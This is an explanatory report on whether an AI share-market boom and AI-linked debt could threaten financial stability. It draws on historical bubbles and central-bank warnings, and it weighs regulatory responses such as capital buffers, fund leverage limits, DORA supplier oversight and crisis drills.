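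A serious payment outage would rarely coincide with severe stress in share markets, even if the two were fairly strongly linked. Suppose such an outage happens once every 20 years on average, and markets are under severe stress 10% of the time. If the two are unrelated, an outage will begin during a period of stress about once every 200 years. If outages were three times as likely during stress as at other times, but still happened once every 20 years overall, one would begin during stress about once every 80 years.

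Cyberattacks and falls in share prices could be related. Geopolitical tensions increase both the threat of attacks by governments and the risk of falling share prices, as DNB pointed out in May. A hostile government might also choose to attack when markets are already weak. It would need to prepare, but once it had access, it could wait for the right moment.

On 1 October, the ECB published a speech titled *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The risks of a cyberattack and of a fall in AI share prices could meet at the hyperscalers, whose cloud services many financial firms use and whose shares make up a large part of investors' AI holdings. A successful attack on one of these companies could interrupt bank services and lower the company's share price on the same day. A major attack carried out with AI might also lead governments to restrict the sale of advanced models, which would reduce the profits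 investors expect from AI companies.

In these cases, the attack would come before the fall in share prices, although demand for protection after a major attack could raise the revenue of some AI companies. A fall in AI shares could in turn affect security, mainly by leaving companies with less money to spend on it. A close link is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and nobody has shown that the two shocks tend to occur together.

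If they did coincide, even investors with enough money could get into trouble. Suppose a fund loses €5 million on futures and has to pay the clearing house by the next morning. It has the cash, but its bank is offline. The clearing house can give the fund more time, or treat it as in default and sell its positions into a falling market. It could easily forgive one late payment, but if hundreds of funds used the same bank, the clearing house might itself run short of the cash it owes to the investors on the other side of those trades.

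## What past booms and past warnings show

The disruption to payments after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a partial precedent for a payments failure during a market slump. American share prices had been falling for about 18 months, following the dot-com boom, when the attacks disrupted the Bank of New York, which settled many trades in US government bonds. Some banks could not send the money they owed, and the Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion to banks the next day. The stock exchange stayed closed for four trading days and prices dropped when it reopened, but no large bank failed. Central banks now often compare the AI boom with the dot-com boom, and the ECB also compares it with the years before the 2008 crisis.

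### Why 2000 and 2008 ended differently

In the late 1990s, investors paid high prices for internet companies, many of which had no profits, while telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% and the S&P 500 by 49%. Companies listed on the Nasdaq lost about $5 trillion in value. But the American recession of 2001 was short and mild, and fewer than 20 American banks failed from 2000 to 2002.

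The 2008 crisis began in American *subprime* mortgages, which are loans to home buyers with weak credit. These mortgages amounted to $1.5 trillion in 2006, according to Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*. That is less than a third of what Nasdaq companies had lost a few years earlier. Yet more than 450 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and unemployment reached 10%.

Most people who lost money on internet shares had bought them with their own savings. In 2008, both the home buyers and many of the investors who financed them had borrowed, often for very short periods. If a company set up by a bank holds $100 billion of mortgage securities and pays for them with three-month loans, it has to renew about $33 billion of loans every month. If lenders refuse for a single month, it must sell a third of its assets or ask the bank for help. Lichtenberg recounts that Citigroup faced this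 problem in December 2007, when it said it would take $49 billion of assets from such companies onto its own balance sheet.

Telecoms companies borrowed heavily, but their failures did not lead to a banking crisis. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, an early form of circular financing, and lost both the sales and the loans when those customers failed. Bondholders and banks also lost money, but the losses were spread across many lenders that could bear them.

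The authorities also had more room to respond in 2001. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, and US government debt to outside investors was about a third of GDP, compared with about 100% now. ECB economists concluded in August 2026 that current interest rates could make it much harder to cushion an AI crash, according to Central Banking's *Europe's stability at risk if AI bubble bursts*.

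### The parallels the ECB drew

In its November review, the ECB said the AI industry's rapid move into debt recalled the dot-com and subprime bubbles. Lichtenberg picks out five similarities with 2008 from the review: obligations that companies don't record as debt, revenue that depends on a company's own financing, credit ratings that bond investors may doubt, loans that last longer than the assets they pay for, and borrowing outside the banks.

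Citigroup's balance sheet did not show investors how much the bank might have to take back, and a hyperscaler's recorded debt similarly leaves out most of the rent it has promised to pay. But Citigroup had to act within weeks because short-term lenders were leaving, whereas a hyperscaler's rent falls due over many years, which gives it time to cut other spending.

Long loans for short-lived equipment are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a data centre with a 15-year loan, the owner still owes 76% after five years, when many of the chips may need replacing. Telecoms lenders had an advantage because fibre-optic cable lasts for decades. Much of it lay unused in 2002, but later owners bought it cheaply and filled it with internet traffic. Unused AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, although the buildings and grid connections keep theirs for longer.

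The telecoms crash also shows that lenders can lose money on a technology that succeeds. The ECB warned in November that a credit-fuelled AI boom could lead to overcapacity and credit losses even if AI transforms the world economy, according to CFi's *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026). In their August blog post, Andersson and colleagues similarly wrote that railways in the 19th century and radio and electricity in the 1920s changed society but also brought steep rises in share prices and severe crashes, as TechCentral.ie reported.

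The ECB also sees important differences from 2008. It says that reforms since then have helped banks withstand recent shocks, and that investment funds and hedge funds hold most of the AI exposure. *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ECB cited the recent collapse of an American hedge fund that had invested in AI with borrowed money as a cautionary example.

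American private credit is also a smaller part of the economy than subprime mortgages were. Ara, citing the ECB, reported that the two markets are about the same size in dollars, but subprime loans equalled 10.9% of American GDP in 2006 and private credit equals roughly half that today. The ECB added that private credit involves little borrowing and that most of its funding is long-term, so investors are less likely to withdraw their money all at once. However, this comparison covers loans to all kinds of companies and leaves out the bonds that hyperscalers sell.

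In a paper for the ECB's forum in Sintra, Slok (2026) went further and argued that long-term funding makes the AI build-out more stable than earlier booms. A pension fund that will owe pensions for 20 years can wait for a data centre to pay off, while a bank's depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Torsten Slok is chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm that sells private credit and owns an insurer, so his employer gains if others accept the argument. The argument holds for pension funds, but a hedge fund that relies on short-term loans can still face a run. Lenders with long-term funding may also lose just as much in the end, though more slowly.

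The American central bank has raised similar concerns. According to the minutes of its October meeting, quoted by CFi, almost all participants discussed what would happen if returns on AI investment disappointed. Most noted that AI debt was growing quickly, largely through complex and opaque arrangements.

### How often steep price rises end in crashes

Comparisons with 2000 and 2008 are biased because people remember the booms that ended badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) avoided this bias in *Bubbles for Fama* by first collecting every steep price rise and then checking what followed. They were testing a claim by the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts.

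"Bubbles for Fama", a 2019 paper by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, identifies 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases the industry then crashed, meaning that its shares fell at least 40% from a peak within the following two years. The chance of a crash for any industry in any two-year period was 14%.

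The risk rose steeply with the size of the price rise:

| Two-year return, absolute and relative to the market | Share of cases followed by a crash |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% |
| At least 100% | 53% |
| At least 150% | 80% |

Fama was still right about average returns. Industries that crashed returned −42% over the two years, the others returned 46%, and the average across all 40 was about zero. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. An investor who spotted the danger and bet against the industry at once could therefore have run out of money before the crash.

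The seven companies at the centre of the AI build-out have more than tripled in value since late 2022, according to Furman. Tripling at a steady rate over four years means gaining about 73% every two years, roughly 43 percentage points more than the whole market. That margin falls just short of the 50% group, whose crash risk was 20%. Chip makers rose much faster and probably passed the 100% threshold in 2023 or 2024, so the result depends heavily on which companies an analyst counts as the AI industry.

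Greenwood, Shleifer and You also looked for features that distinguished the crashes. Before a crash, prices tended to accelerate and become more volatile, more companies issued new shares, the market's price-earnings ratio rose, and younger companies rose more than older ones. Today's evidence is mixed. The cyclically adjusted ratio was close to its record in August, and the ECB reports a sharp increase in IPOs, which it says often comes near a market peak. But the study counts how many companies issue shares, so a few giant offerings would barely change its measure. Older companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have also led much of the AI boom.

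In the American data, sales growth did not help to distinguish the industries that crashed from those that did not, though it had some predictive power abroad. Profits might work better, but the study did not test them. The real and growing revenue that optimists often cite for today's AI companies is therefore only modest reassurance about their share prices, although it clearly helps them repay their debts.

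Forty cases is a small number, and they are not independent. Four are technology industries that rose together in the late 1990s. The researchers repeated the test on 107 price rises in 31 other countries and found that 53 were followed by a crash, almost the same proportion, but many of those rises also belonged to worldwide booms.

### When a burst bubble damages the economy

A crash in an industry's shares need not do much harm to everyone else. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016), in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*, compared recessions in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They grouped the recessions by whether a bubble in shares or housing had burst and by how fast credit had grown beforehand. They counted a large price rise as a bubble only if prices later fell by at least 15%, and left out data from 2007 onwards so that the 2008 crisis would not dominate the results.

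In an ordinary recession, output per person fell by about 1% in the first year and was 7% above its starting level after five years. After a share bubble burst, it fell by about 2% and was 4% above its starting level after five years. After a housing bubble with rapid credit growth, it was still below its starting level five years later.

Debt explains much of the difference, because most people borrow to buy a home but few borrow to buy shares. A fall in house prices can therefore lead to forced sales and bank losses, and indebted owners also cut their spending to repay their loans.

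It is less clear how much debt adds to the damage from a share bubble. In their 2016 article, Jordà and colleagues found no significant difference between share bubbles with fast and slow credit growth. But Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*, a summary of the same economists' research, ranks debt-fuelled share bubbles as more damaging than those without much credit. In both accounts, housing bubbles financed by credit are the worst.

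On this evidence, an AI crash would more likely resemble 2001 than 2008, because most households have not borrowed to invest in AI. An extra first-year loss of about 1% of output is not far from Furman's estimate that a reversal would slow American growth by half a percentage point. But the historical figures describe recessions, so they do not show how often a fall in shares causes one, and the fall in October 1987 did not. Jordà and colleagues caution that a recession can also cause shares to fall, which would make the bubble look more harmful than it was.

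The comparison is weakest for the newest forms of AI financing. The study measures lending by banks, but bond investors and private credit funds provide much of the money for data centres. Data centres built with borrowed money are also partly property investments. If many of them stood empty, families would not lose their homes, as they might in a housing crash, but lenders could suffer losses that a typical share bubble would not cause.

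### Credit and asset prices together

In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues studied when financial crises happen, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, as described in Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022). For businesses, they combined growth in corporate debt with growth in share prices. For households, they used household debt and house prices.

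When debt and prices had both grown unusually fast over three years, a crisis followed within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% when neither had. Debt growth counted as fast if it was in the top fifth of the sample, and price growth if it was in the top third.

American share prices probably meet the second condition, since the S&P 500 rose by roughly two thirds in the three years to November 2026. Debt is harder to judge. AI companies and their partners issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026 up to October, or about 2% of GDP. Three such years would add about 6% of GDP to business debt if nobody repaid anything and other companies' debts grew in line with the economy. That would be a large increase, but other companies might borrow less, especially at today's interest rates.

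The 40% figure applies to countries where total business or household debt has surged, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI. Even in those countries, most of the episodes did not lead to a crisis within three years. But statistics on outstanding debt miss much of what AI companies have promised to pay, so the usual measure could look normal while the risk was growing.

### Warnings since 2024 and what share prices did

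In November 2024, two years before the November 2026 warnings, the ECB wrote that the market's dependence on a few large companies raised concerns about an AI-related price bubble, according to Reuters' *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024).

Other institutions followed in the autumn of 2025. The Bank of England said in October that share prices "appear stretched", especially for technology companies focused on AI, and warned of a "sharp market correction", as quoted by FinTelegram. In December it added that trillions of dollars of debt would fund the AI industry's growth over the next five years, according to a post on an investors' forum titled *Bank of England*. The IMF compared the boom with the dot-com years. But its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a bust was unlikely to threaten the whole financial system, because companies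 had financed little of the boom with debt.

In November 2025, DNB warned of abrupt corrections and pointed to historically high share valuations, particularly in the United States, but did not mention AI (*Financial stability outlook remains concerning*). Nine days later, the ECB said that market sentiment could turn suddenly if AI companies' earnings fell short. Its vice-president at the time, Luis de Guindos, spoke of the risk of an "accident", according to *ECB warns on stretched AI valuations and sovereign debt risks*.

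The S&P 500 fell sharply on 5 November 2026 but was still higher than on the day of any of these warnings. The approximate changes below exclude dividends.

| Date | Institution | Warning | S&P 500 from then to 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | ECB | Possible AI bubble | Up 24% |
| 8 October 2025 | Bank of England | Stretched prices and a possible sharp correction | Up 8% |
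| 14 October 2025 | IMF | Prices well above what profits justify | Up 10% |
| 17 November 2025 | DNB | Very high American valuations | Up 10% |
| 26 November 2025 | ECB | Sudden change of sentiment if AI earnings disappoint | Up 8% |

Prices rose unevenly. In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek made investors question how many chips AI would need, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In April 2025, the S&P 500 was about 16% below its level at the time of the ECB's first warning, but the cause was American tariffs. The market then recovered and set a series of records.

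The warnings in the spring of 2026 dealt more with how companies were financing AI. In January, BIS economists had noted in *Financing the AI boom* that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing. In April, the IMF still expected a slowdown to have a modest effect on financial stability. In May, the ECB focused on private credit, while DNB mentioned possible losses in highly valued markets but named AI mainly as a cause of cyber risk.

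By summer, Adrian was worried about borrowing by AI companies and by investors in their shares and bonds, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. In August, Andersson and colleagues wrote that research on past technologies suggested a correction was "likely", as quoted in TechSpot's *European Central Bank warns AI bubble burst could trigger systemic fallout*. Nvidia was then worth more than $5 trillion, according to Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026).

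This was closer to a forecast than most of the institutions' statements, and a correction followed. The Nasdaq-100 lost about 13% between early October and 24 November. That fall also came within six months of Sleijpen's remark in May that a correction had become more likely. Neither statement shows much forecasting skill, because corrections are common.

### Whether the institutions warn too often

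The S&P 500 has fallen by at least 10% about once every two years since the Second World War. If such falls came at random at that rate, a warning issued on any day would have a 39% chance of being followed by one within a year and a 78% chance within three years. An institution that reports on risks every six months can always point to a recent warning when prices fall, so critics are right that it deserves little credit for having issued one.

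Greenwood, Shleifer and You set a two-year limit partly so that a warning would not count as correct because of a much later crash. The economist Robert Shiller warned of a bubble in American shares in December 1996. Prices then doubled, and even at their low in 2003 they were higher than when he gave the warning. Under the study's rule, the crash in 2000 would not make his warning correct. The same two-year limit for the ECB's warning of November 2024 passed last month without a 40% fall in the American market.

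But the institutions do not always warn of a crisis. In April 2006, the IMF wrote that the spread of credit risk among many investors had made the financial system more resilient. Its own evaluators concluded in 2011 that it had given few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. A false alarm about AI would be embarrassing, but less serious than that failure.

The institutions can also reply that their warnings are not advice on when to sell shares. The ECB says its review is meant to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks. Sleijpen said in November 2025 that the question was no longer whether shocks would occur "but when and where", and that the Netherlands had to be prepared.

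Preparing for a crash usually costs much less than trying to time it. An investor who sold American shares at the ECB's first warning and stayed out missed a gain of about 24%. Suppose a bank raises an extra €1 billion of capital, which costs it €50 million a year more than borrowing the money would. If the extra capital would prevent €2 billion of damage in a crisis, it is worth having if the chance of a crisis is above 2.5% a year, or once in 40 years. A supervisor could therefore be right to repeat the same advice for decades without a crisis.

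This defence works only if a warning tells people what to prepare for. Some shock will always occur somewhere, so Sleijpen's statement could hardly be proved wrong, and on its own it gives a bank no reason to act differently. The ECB's estimate of AI companies' unrecorded commitments is more useful, because a bank can check which of its customers depend on them. Vague warnings can even do harm if they come so often that people stop reading them.

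In 2025, Gourinchas argued that a bust would probably stay contained because the boom relied little on debt. That argument is now much weaker, so the warnings of late 2026 do more than repeat the earlier ones. Historically, high share prices alone have been a poor guide to financial crises, but there is more reason for concern when debt is also growing quickly.

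## What regulators and governments can do

Most of the measures that the IMF, DNB, the ECB and the ESRB favour would limit the damage after a fall in AI shares, but none would prevent the fall. The IMF put resilience, transparency and preparedness first because governments and central banks have little room to support the economy, as Xinhua reported in October.

| Measure | Who favours it | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
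|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital that authorities can release in a downturn | ECB | National authorities, with the ECB able to go further | In force across the banking union, with increases due in three countries |
| Extra capital for bank loans to AI and private credit | IMF | Bank regulators | An IMF proposal |
| Limits on funds' borrowing and withdrawals | IMF, ECB, ESRB | EU lawmakers and national authorities | EU rules for some funds since April 2026 |
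| Better data on private credit and AI financing | IMF, ECB | EU and American regulators | Large gaps remain |
| Stress tests with an AI correction | IMF | Supervisors | The IMF has run one, and the next EU-wide bank test is due in 2027 |
| Oversight of critical IT suppliers | IMF, ESRB | EU authorities | In force since January 2025 |
| Drills with energy and telecoms firms | DNB | The firms and national governments | A DNB recommendation |
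| Lower public deficits | IMF, ECB | National governments | EU limits in force, with an exemption for defence |
| Closer integration of EU capital markets | DNB, ECB | EU governments and the European Parliament | Incomplete |

### Bank capital

A releasable buffer is capital that a bank must hold in normal times but may use once the authorities lift the requirement. Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to 10% of them, including a releasable buffer of 2%. It holds exactly €100 million. If it loses €15 million on its loans, the remaining €85 million of capital supports only €850 million of loans, so the bank must cut lending by €135 million or find new capital. If the authorities release the buffer, the requirement drops to 8% and the bank can keep all its remaining loans. DNB similarly lowered the buffers of the three largest Dutch banks in March 2020.

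The ECB wants countries to keep their buffers. It argues that the requirements are not holding back lending and that widespread losses have not emerged, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). Cyprus will introduce a buffer of 1% on 31 December. Lithuania will raise its buffer from 1% to 1.25% in August 2027, and Croatia will raise its from 2% to 2.25% that October. Authorities can release a buffer overnight, but banks usually get a year's notice of an increase, so authorities have to raise buffers well before a crisis.

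As the banks' supervisor, the ECB (2026) announced on 19 November that it would keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. Its warnings about AI have therefore not led it to demand much more capital from banks as a whole.

The rate of the most common releasable buffer, the *countercyclical buffer*, depends on the borrower's country. A Dutch bank that lends to an American company normally applies the American rate, which has stayed at zero since the United States introduced the buffer. Raising the Dutch rate would therefore not require Dutch banks to hold more capital against loans to American data centres.

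In the IMF's proposal, Vamvakidis and Wu suggest capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposures to AI, private credit and other non-bank sectors. A concentration requirement limits how much a bank can lend to one borrower or group. For example, from 2018 to 2023, France barred its largest banks from lending more than 5% of their capital to any single large, heavily indebted French company. It then replaced the limit with an extra capital requirement.

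Such rules would cover little bank financing in the euro area. By June, the area's banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain, EconoTimes reported, although this excludes some financing booked elsewhere. An extra capital requirement of 5% of that amount would add about €1.2 billion. The same percentage would add about $50 billion at the largest American banks, whose exposure is close to $1 trillion. But American regulators have been loosening requirements, and in November 2025 they eased a capital rule for those banks.

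### Limits on borrowing and withdrawals at funds

A limit on leverage reduces forced sales. The €300 million share fund described earlier had leverage of three and had to sell €60 million of shares after a 10% fall. With leverage of 1.75, it would have to sell only €22.5 million to restore its original leverage.

Since April 2026, EU law has limited leverage to 1.75 times net assets for funds that make loans and let investors withdraw. The limit is three times for loan funds that don't allow withdrawals, and many older funds have until 2029 to comply. The limits do not apply to hedge funds that borrow to buy AI shares or government bonds.

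National authorities can set limits for such funds if the funds endanger financial stability. Ireland and Luxembourg did this in 2024 for funds that British pension schemes used to hedge against changes in interest rates. Those funds must now be able to survive a rise of three percentage points in British government bond yields. In September 2022, similar funds had to sell British government bonds so fast that the Bank of England stepped in to buy them.

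A badly designed leverage limit can cause the sales it is supposed to prevent. When prices fall, leverage rises, so a fund at its limit breaches it without borrowing more and may have to sell assets to comply. The EU rules for loan funds give managers a reasonable time to correct a breach they couldn't control.

A fund can require longer notice for withdrawals or charge the investors who leave. In the earlier example of a bond fund that had to raise cash quickly, the investors who stayed lost about €0.4 million. A charge of about 2.7% on the €15 million withdrawn would have covered that loss and removed the advantage of leaving first. Since April, managers of most EU funds that allow withdrawals have had to choose at least two tools of this kind. They usually decide for themselves when to use these tools, and may wait too long because a charge or a delay can alarm investors.

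The ESRB recommended EU legislation on such tools in December 2017, so the process took more than eight years. In its *Risk Monitor 2025*, the ESRB still found high leverage and persistent liquidity risk among investment funds. The ECB asked for a comprehensive response in May, according to MLex's *Policy action needed on non-banks amid high financial stability risks, ECB says* (2026). The ECB's May review also called on countries to carry out international reforms they had already agreed to. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, issued recommendations on fund withdrawals in 2023 and on non-bank leverage in 2025, but it cannot enforce them.

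For hedge funds, the IMF recommends closer monitoring, targeted rules and changes to how markets work, according to Xinhua. One possible rule is a minimum safety margin on loans against government bonds. If lenders had to require a 4% margin, the fund in the basis trade example could buy only $50 million of bonds with its $2 million, instead of $100 million. The fund would be less likely to face a sudden demand for cash. But hedge funds would buy fewer government bonds, so governments might have to pay slightly higher yields.

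### Data and stress tests

Euro-area banks report nearly every company loan above €25,000 to a shared central-bank database called AnaCredit. Private credit funds do not report to it in the same way. If five funds and two banks have lent to one data-centre company, a supervisor may see only the two bank loans. The ECB wants better data on private credit, and the IMF wants more data on hedge funds, whose "overall opacity" it sees as a risk, according to Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026).

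Circular deals need a different kind of disclosure. The ECB wrote in November that AI financing "remains opaque" because of interlinked ownership and mutual commitments. American companies must report how much revenue comes from each customer that provides 10% or more of the total, but they don't have to name the customer. A more useful rule would make a supplier publish its sales to companies it has invested in or lent to. Investors could then see, for example, that $20 billion of a chipmaker's $100 billion in sales came from customers to which it had provided $15 billion.

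Such a rule would have to come from American regulators, since most of the suppliers are American. It would also be cheap, because the companies already have the numbers.

Regulators can use the data in stress tests to see who would run short of capital or cash. The ESRB helps write the adverse scenario for the EU-wide bank test, so the 2027 test could include an AI correction. A useful scenario would combine lower share prices with losses on data-centre debt and investment funds withdrawing their deposits. A second version could assume that AI succeeds and software companies default, because banks might pass one scenario and fail the other.

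Testing banks one by one can miss forced selling. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise €1 billion in a crisis by selling the same kind of corporate bond. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but if buyers want only €4 billion of the bonds, most of the plans will fail. Someone has to add up all ten plans to see the shortfall. The Bank of England has run a test like this with banks and non-banks, and in December 2025 it began another on private markets.

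If a bank does poorly in a stress test, its supervisor can make it hold more capital. Supervisors seldom have a similar power over funds, so a test of non-banks may reveal a problem that nobody has the authority to fix.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to manage their IT risks, test their systems and check their suppliers. They must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovering it. Supervisors can then warn other firms that use the same software.

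The most important firms must also hire specialists to attack their live systems at least once every three years. That is a long interval given how quickly attackers now exploit flaws. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, in more than 70% of cases reported in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. That share has more than doubled since 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days. A bank that passed its test in January may have serious flaws by June, so it also needs continuous checks.

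DORA's main innovation is direct European oversight of suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms. In November 2025, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets published a first list of 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes.

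They cannot order a supplier to make those changes. If it refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with yearly turnover of €100 billion would pay at most about €500 million. If it ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service. This is hard to do because moving a large bank to another cloud provider can take years.

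The first list also contained no specialist AI developer or specialist cybersecurity company, so the oversight did not yet address any concern DNB may have had about reliance on a few security firms in particular.

In July, the ESRB asked authorities to consider the risks from the most advanced AI models in their supervision, according to Sveriges Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Supervisors can do this without a new law because DORA already lets them ask tougher questions. The IMF also wants better incident reporting and closer oversight of critical suppliers. Many countries outside the EU have weaker rules on both.

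### Drills with energy and telecoms companies

Regular joint drills can reveal dependencies that a single bank would miss when testing its own plans. Suppose ten banks each have a generator with two days of fuel and a contract for more diesel. In a joint drill, they discover that all ten contracts are with the same company, which has only four lorries and has promised to supply hospitals first.

DNB held an exercise in April that covered the financial sector. It wants such drills to include the energy and telecoms sectors too, and it has called for better crisis planning across Europe, Gore-Langton reported. DNB can press banks, insurers and pension funds to take part, but it has no authority over power companies or mobile networks, so it depends on their cooperation or on the government.

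European planning has moved slowly. In 2021, the ESRB recommended a system for EU authorities to coordinate their response to a major cyberattack, and the authorities began setting it up in 2024. Coordination matters most in the first hours. If one country closes its payment system while its neighbours keep theirs open, banks that operate across those borders may be unable to send money where it is needed.

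Drills are cheap compared with capital, and they help in accidental outages as well as attacks. But they prepare people for the failures the organisers have thought of, and they cannot substitute for a power supply or a second cloud provider.

### Lower public deficits

The IMF wants governments to put their debt on a sustainable path, and the ECB called deficit reduction "overdue" in its November review. Raising taxes or cutting spending would help, but the effect builds slowly. A government that improves its budget balance by a further 0.5% of GDP each year for four years ends up with debt about 5% of GDP lower than it otherwise would. It could then borrow that much in a crisis and owe no more than if it had not acted.

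National parliaments decide on budgets. EU rules in force since 2024 require countries with debt above 90% of GDP to reduce it by an average of one percentage point of GDP a year over the long run. Until 2028, many governments are allowed to exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year to pay for defence. The exemption may be justified on security grounds, but it works against the ECB's advice.

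The main economic objection is timing. Spending cuts reduce demand, so a government that made them during an AI slump would deepen it. Cutting deficits while the economy is growing is safer but politically harder, because voters would feel the cuts without seeing the crisis that the cuts might soften. European cuts also would not reduce the American deficit, which has more influence on bond yields worldwide.

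### Closer European capital markets

DNB argued in November that closer ties between EU banking and investment markets would help companies make more of opportunities such as AI. It said this would take "political will and courage". EconoTimes reported that the ECB also wants faster progress on the *savings and investments union*, the EU's plan to make it easier to invest across national borders. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving supervision of the most important cross-border exchanges and clearing houses to an EU authority.

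Integrating Europe's capital markets could make losses easier to bear. If a German AI company borrows €100 million from local banks and fails, the banks lose the money and may lend less to other local borrowers. If the company had instead raised the same amount by selling shares to savers across Europe, many people would lose a little and no bank would be in trouble. Savers might also depend less on a few American companies if they had more European ones to invest in.

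A larger capital market would also move more money to non-banks, where protections are weaker. Vujčić made this point two days before the ECB review came out and argued that broader market finance should come with stronger system-wide safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026). If lawmakers free up investment before adding the safeguards, integration could increase the risk for several years.

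The ECB also wants governments to complete the banking union. The Commission proposed common European deposit insurance in 2015, but national schemes still insure deposits. Depositors in a heavily indebted country may therefore trust their bank less than depositors elsewhere trust an equally safe one.

### Why central banks seldom raise rates against a share boom

Higher interest rates tend to lower share prices, so a central bank could raise rates to try to bring down AI shares. Most central banks prefer not to, because a rise large enough to do that would also hurt the rest of the economy.

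By the formula used earlier, a share with a required return of 8% and growth of 5% would lose 25% of its value if the required return rose to 9% permanently. But central banks mostly control short-term rates, and only for a time. If the required return rose to 9% for only two years, the share would lose about 2%. A hyperscaler that expects to earn 15% on a data centre would hardly notice paying 6% on its debt instead of 5%. A family with a €300,000 variable-rate mortgage would pay €3,000 more a year.

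Central banks also have trouble recognising a bubble in time. If a central bank had raised rates when the ECB first warned about AI in November 2024, it would have slowed the economy for two years while share prices kept rising.

Past attempts to restrain asset prices or borrowing by raising interest rates have gone badly. The Bank of Japan raised its main rate from 2.5% in May 1989 to 6% in August 1990, partly to restrain share and land prices. Share prices fell by almost half within a year of their peak, and a long period of weak growth followed, though bad bank loans caused much of the damage. Sweden's central bank raised its rate from 0.25% to 2% in 2010 and 2011, partly because households were borrowing so much. Inflation then fell well below the bank's target, and by 2015 the bank had cut the rate below zero.

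The best argument for using interest rates is that they reach everyone who borrows. Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in 2013 that monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks". A hedge fund can avoid a rule written for banks, but it still pays more for its loans when rates rise. This argument has become stronger as AI companies and investors have borrowed more. But Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, found that the harm from lost jobs usually outweighed the benefit, because higher rates reduced the probability of a crisis only slightly.

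Major central banks are already raising rates to fight inflation, according to the ECB's November review, and this also restrains the AI boom. Raising rates further for that purpose would make government borrowing more expensive. The ECB is especially poorly placed to try, because its rates have little influence on American share prices.

### Whether tighter rules would slow useful investment

Stricter rules would make some AI projects more expensive. Suppose a bank has to hold an extra €5 million of capital against a €100 million data-centre loan, and capital costs it five percentage points a year more than borrowed money. Its costs rise by €250,000 a year, so it might charge 6.75% interest instead of 6.5%. The higher rate would stop only barely profitable projects, which are also the most likely to default.

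A more serious problem is that borrowers may turn to lenders the rules don't cover. Researchers who studied British banks from 1998 to 2007 found that when regulators raised capital requirements, foreign banks' branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. Private credit funds could similarly replace bank lending to data centres today. Banks would be safer, but some of the risk would move to funds that supervisors know less about and that banks often lend to.

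Tighter limits on funds, better data on private credit and extra capital for banks would work better together than separately. Better data is the easiest of the three to justify, since disclosure doesn't prevent any investment that a well-informed lender would want to make.

### Simpler rules for banks

The EU is trying to simplify its banking rules while its authorities warn of growing risks. The ECB's Governing Council supports an "ambitious reform agenda" for simplification, provided it preserves resilience, according to Newsquawk's *ECB Paper*. In December 2025 the ECB proposed merging banks' capital buffers into two, one releasable and one not.

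Simplifying the rules need not make banks weaker. A bank that must hold 10% capital in total is just as safe with two buffers as with five, and the authorities might find it easier to see how much they could release. Combining the separate reports that banks file after a cyberattack would make banks more resilient, because staff could spend the first hours repairing systems.

The danger is that simplifying the rules becomes a reason to require less capital overall. Banks have an interest in arguing for this, and looser American rules let them claim to be at a disadvantage. Lawmakers who want to keep the system equally safe can check how much capital each proposal would remove.

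### What European authorities cannot reach

DNB and the ECB can only prepare European investors and banks for the consequences of US companies' decisions. They cannot stop Nvidia from investing in its customers or make Meta record a lease earlier. An insurer in the EU, for example, must normally hold enough capital to survive a fall of roughly 39% in the listed shares it owns. Under the new Dutch pension system, funds pass most investment losses on to their members, so an extra capital rule would do little to protect them.

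The EU has more influence over the services that American companies sell in Europe. Under DORA, a supplier from outside the EU that is designated critical must have an EU subsidiary within a year, or European financial firms may no longer use it. The authorities can then inspect the subsidiary's office, but they examine cloud security, not how the parent company pays for its data centres.

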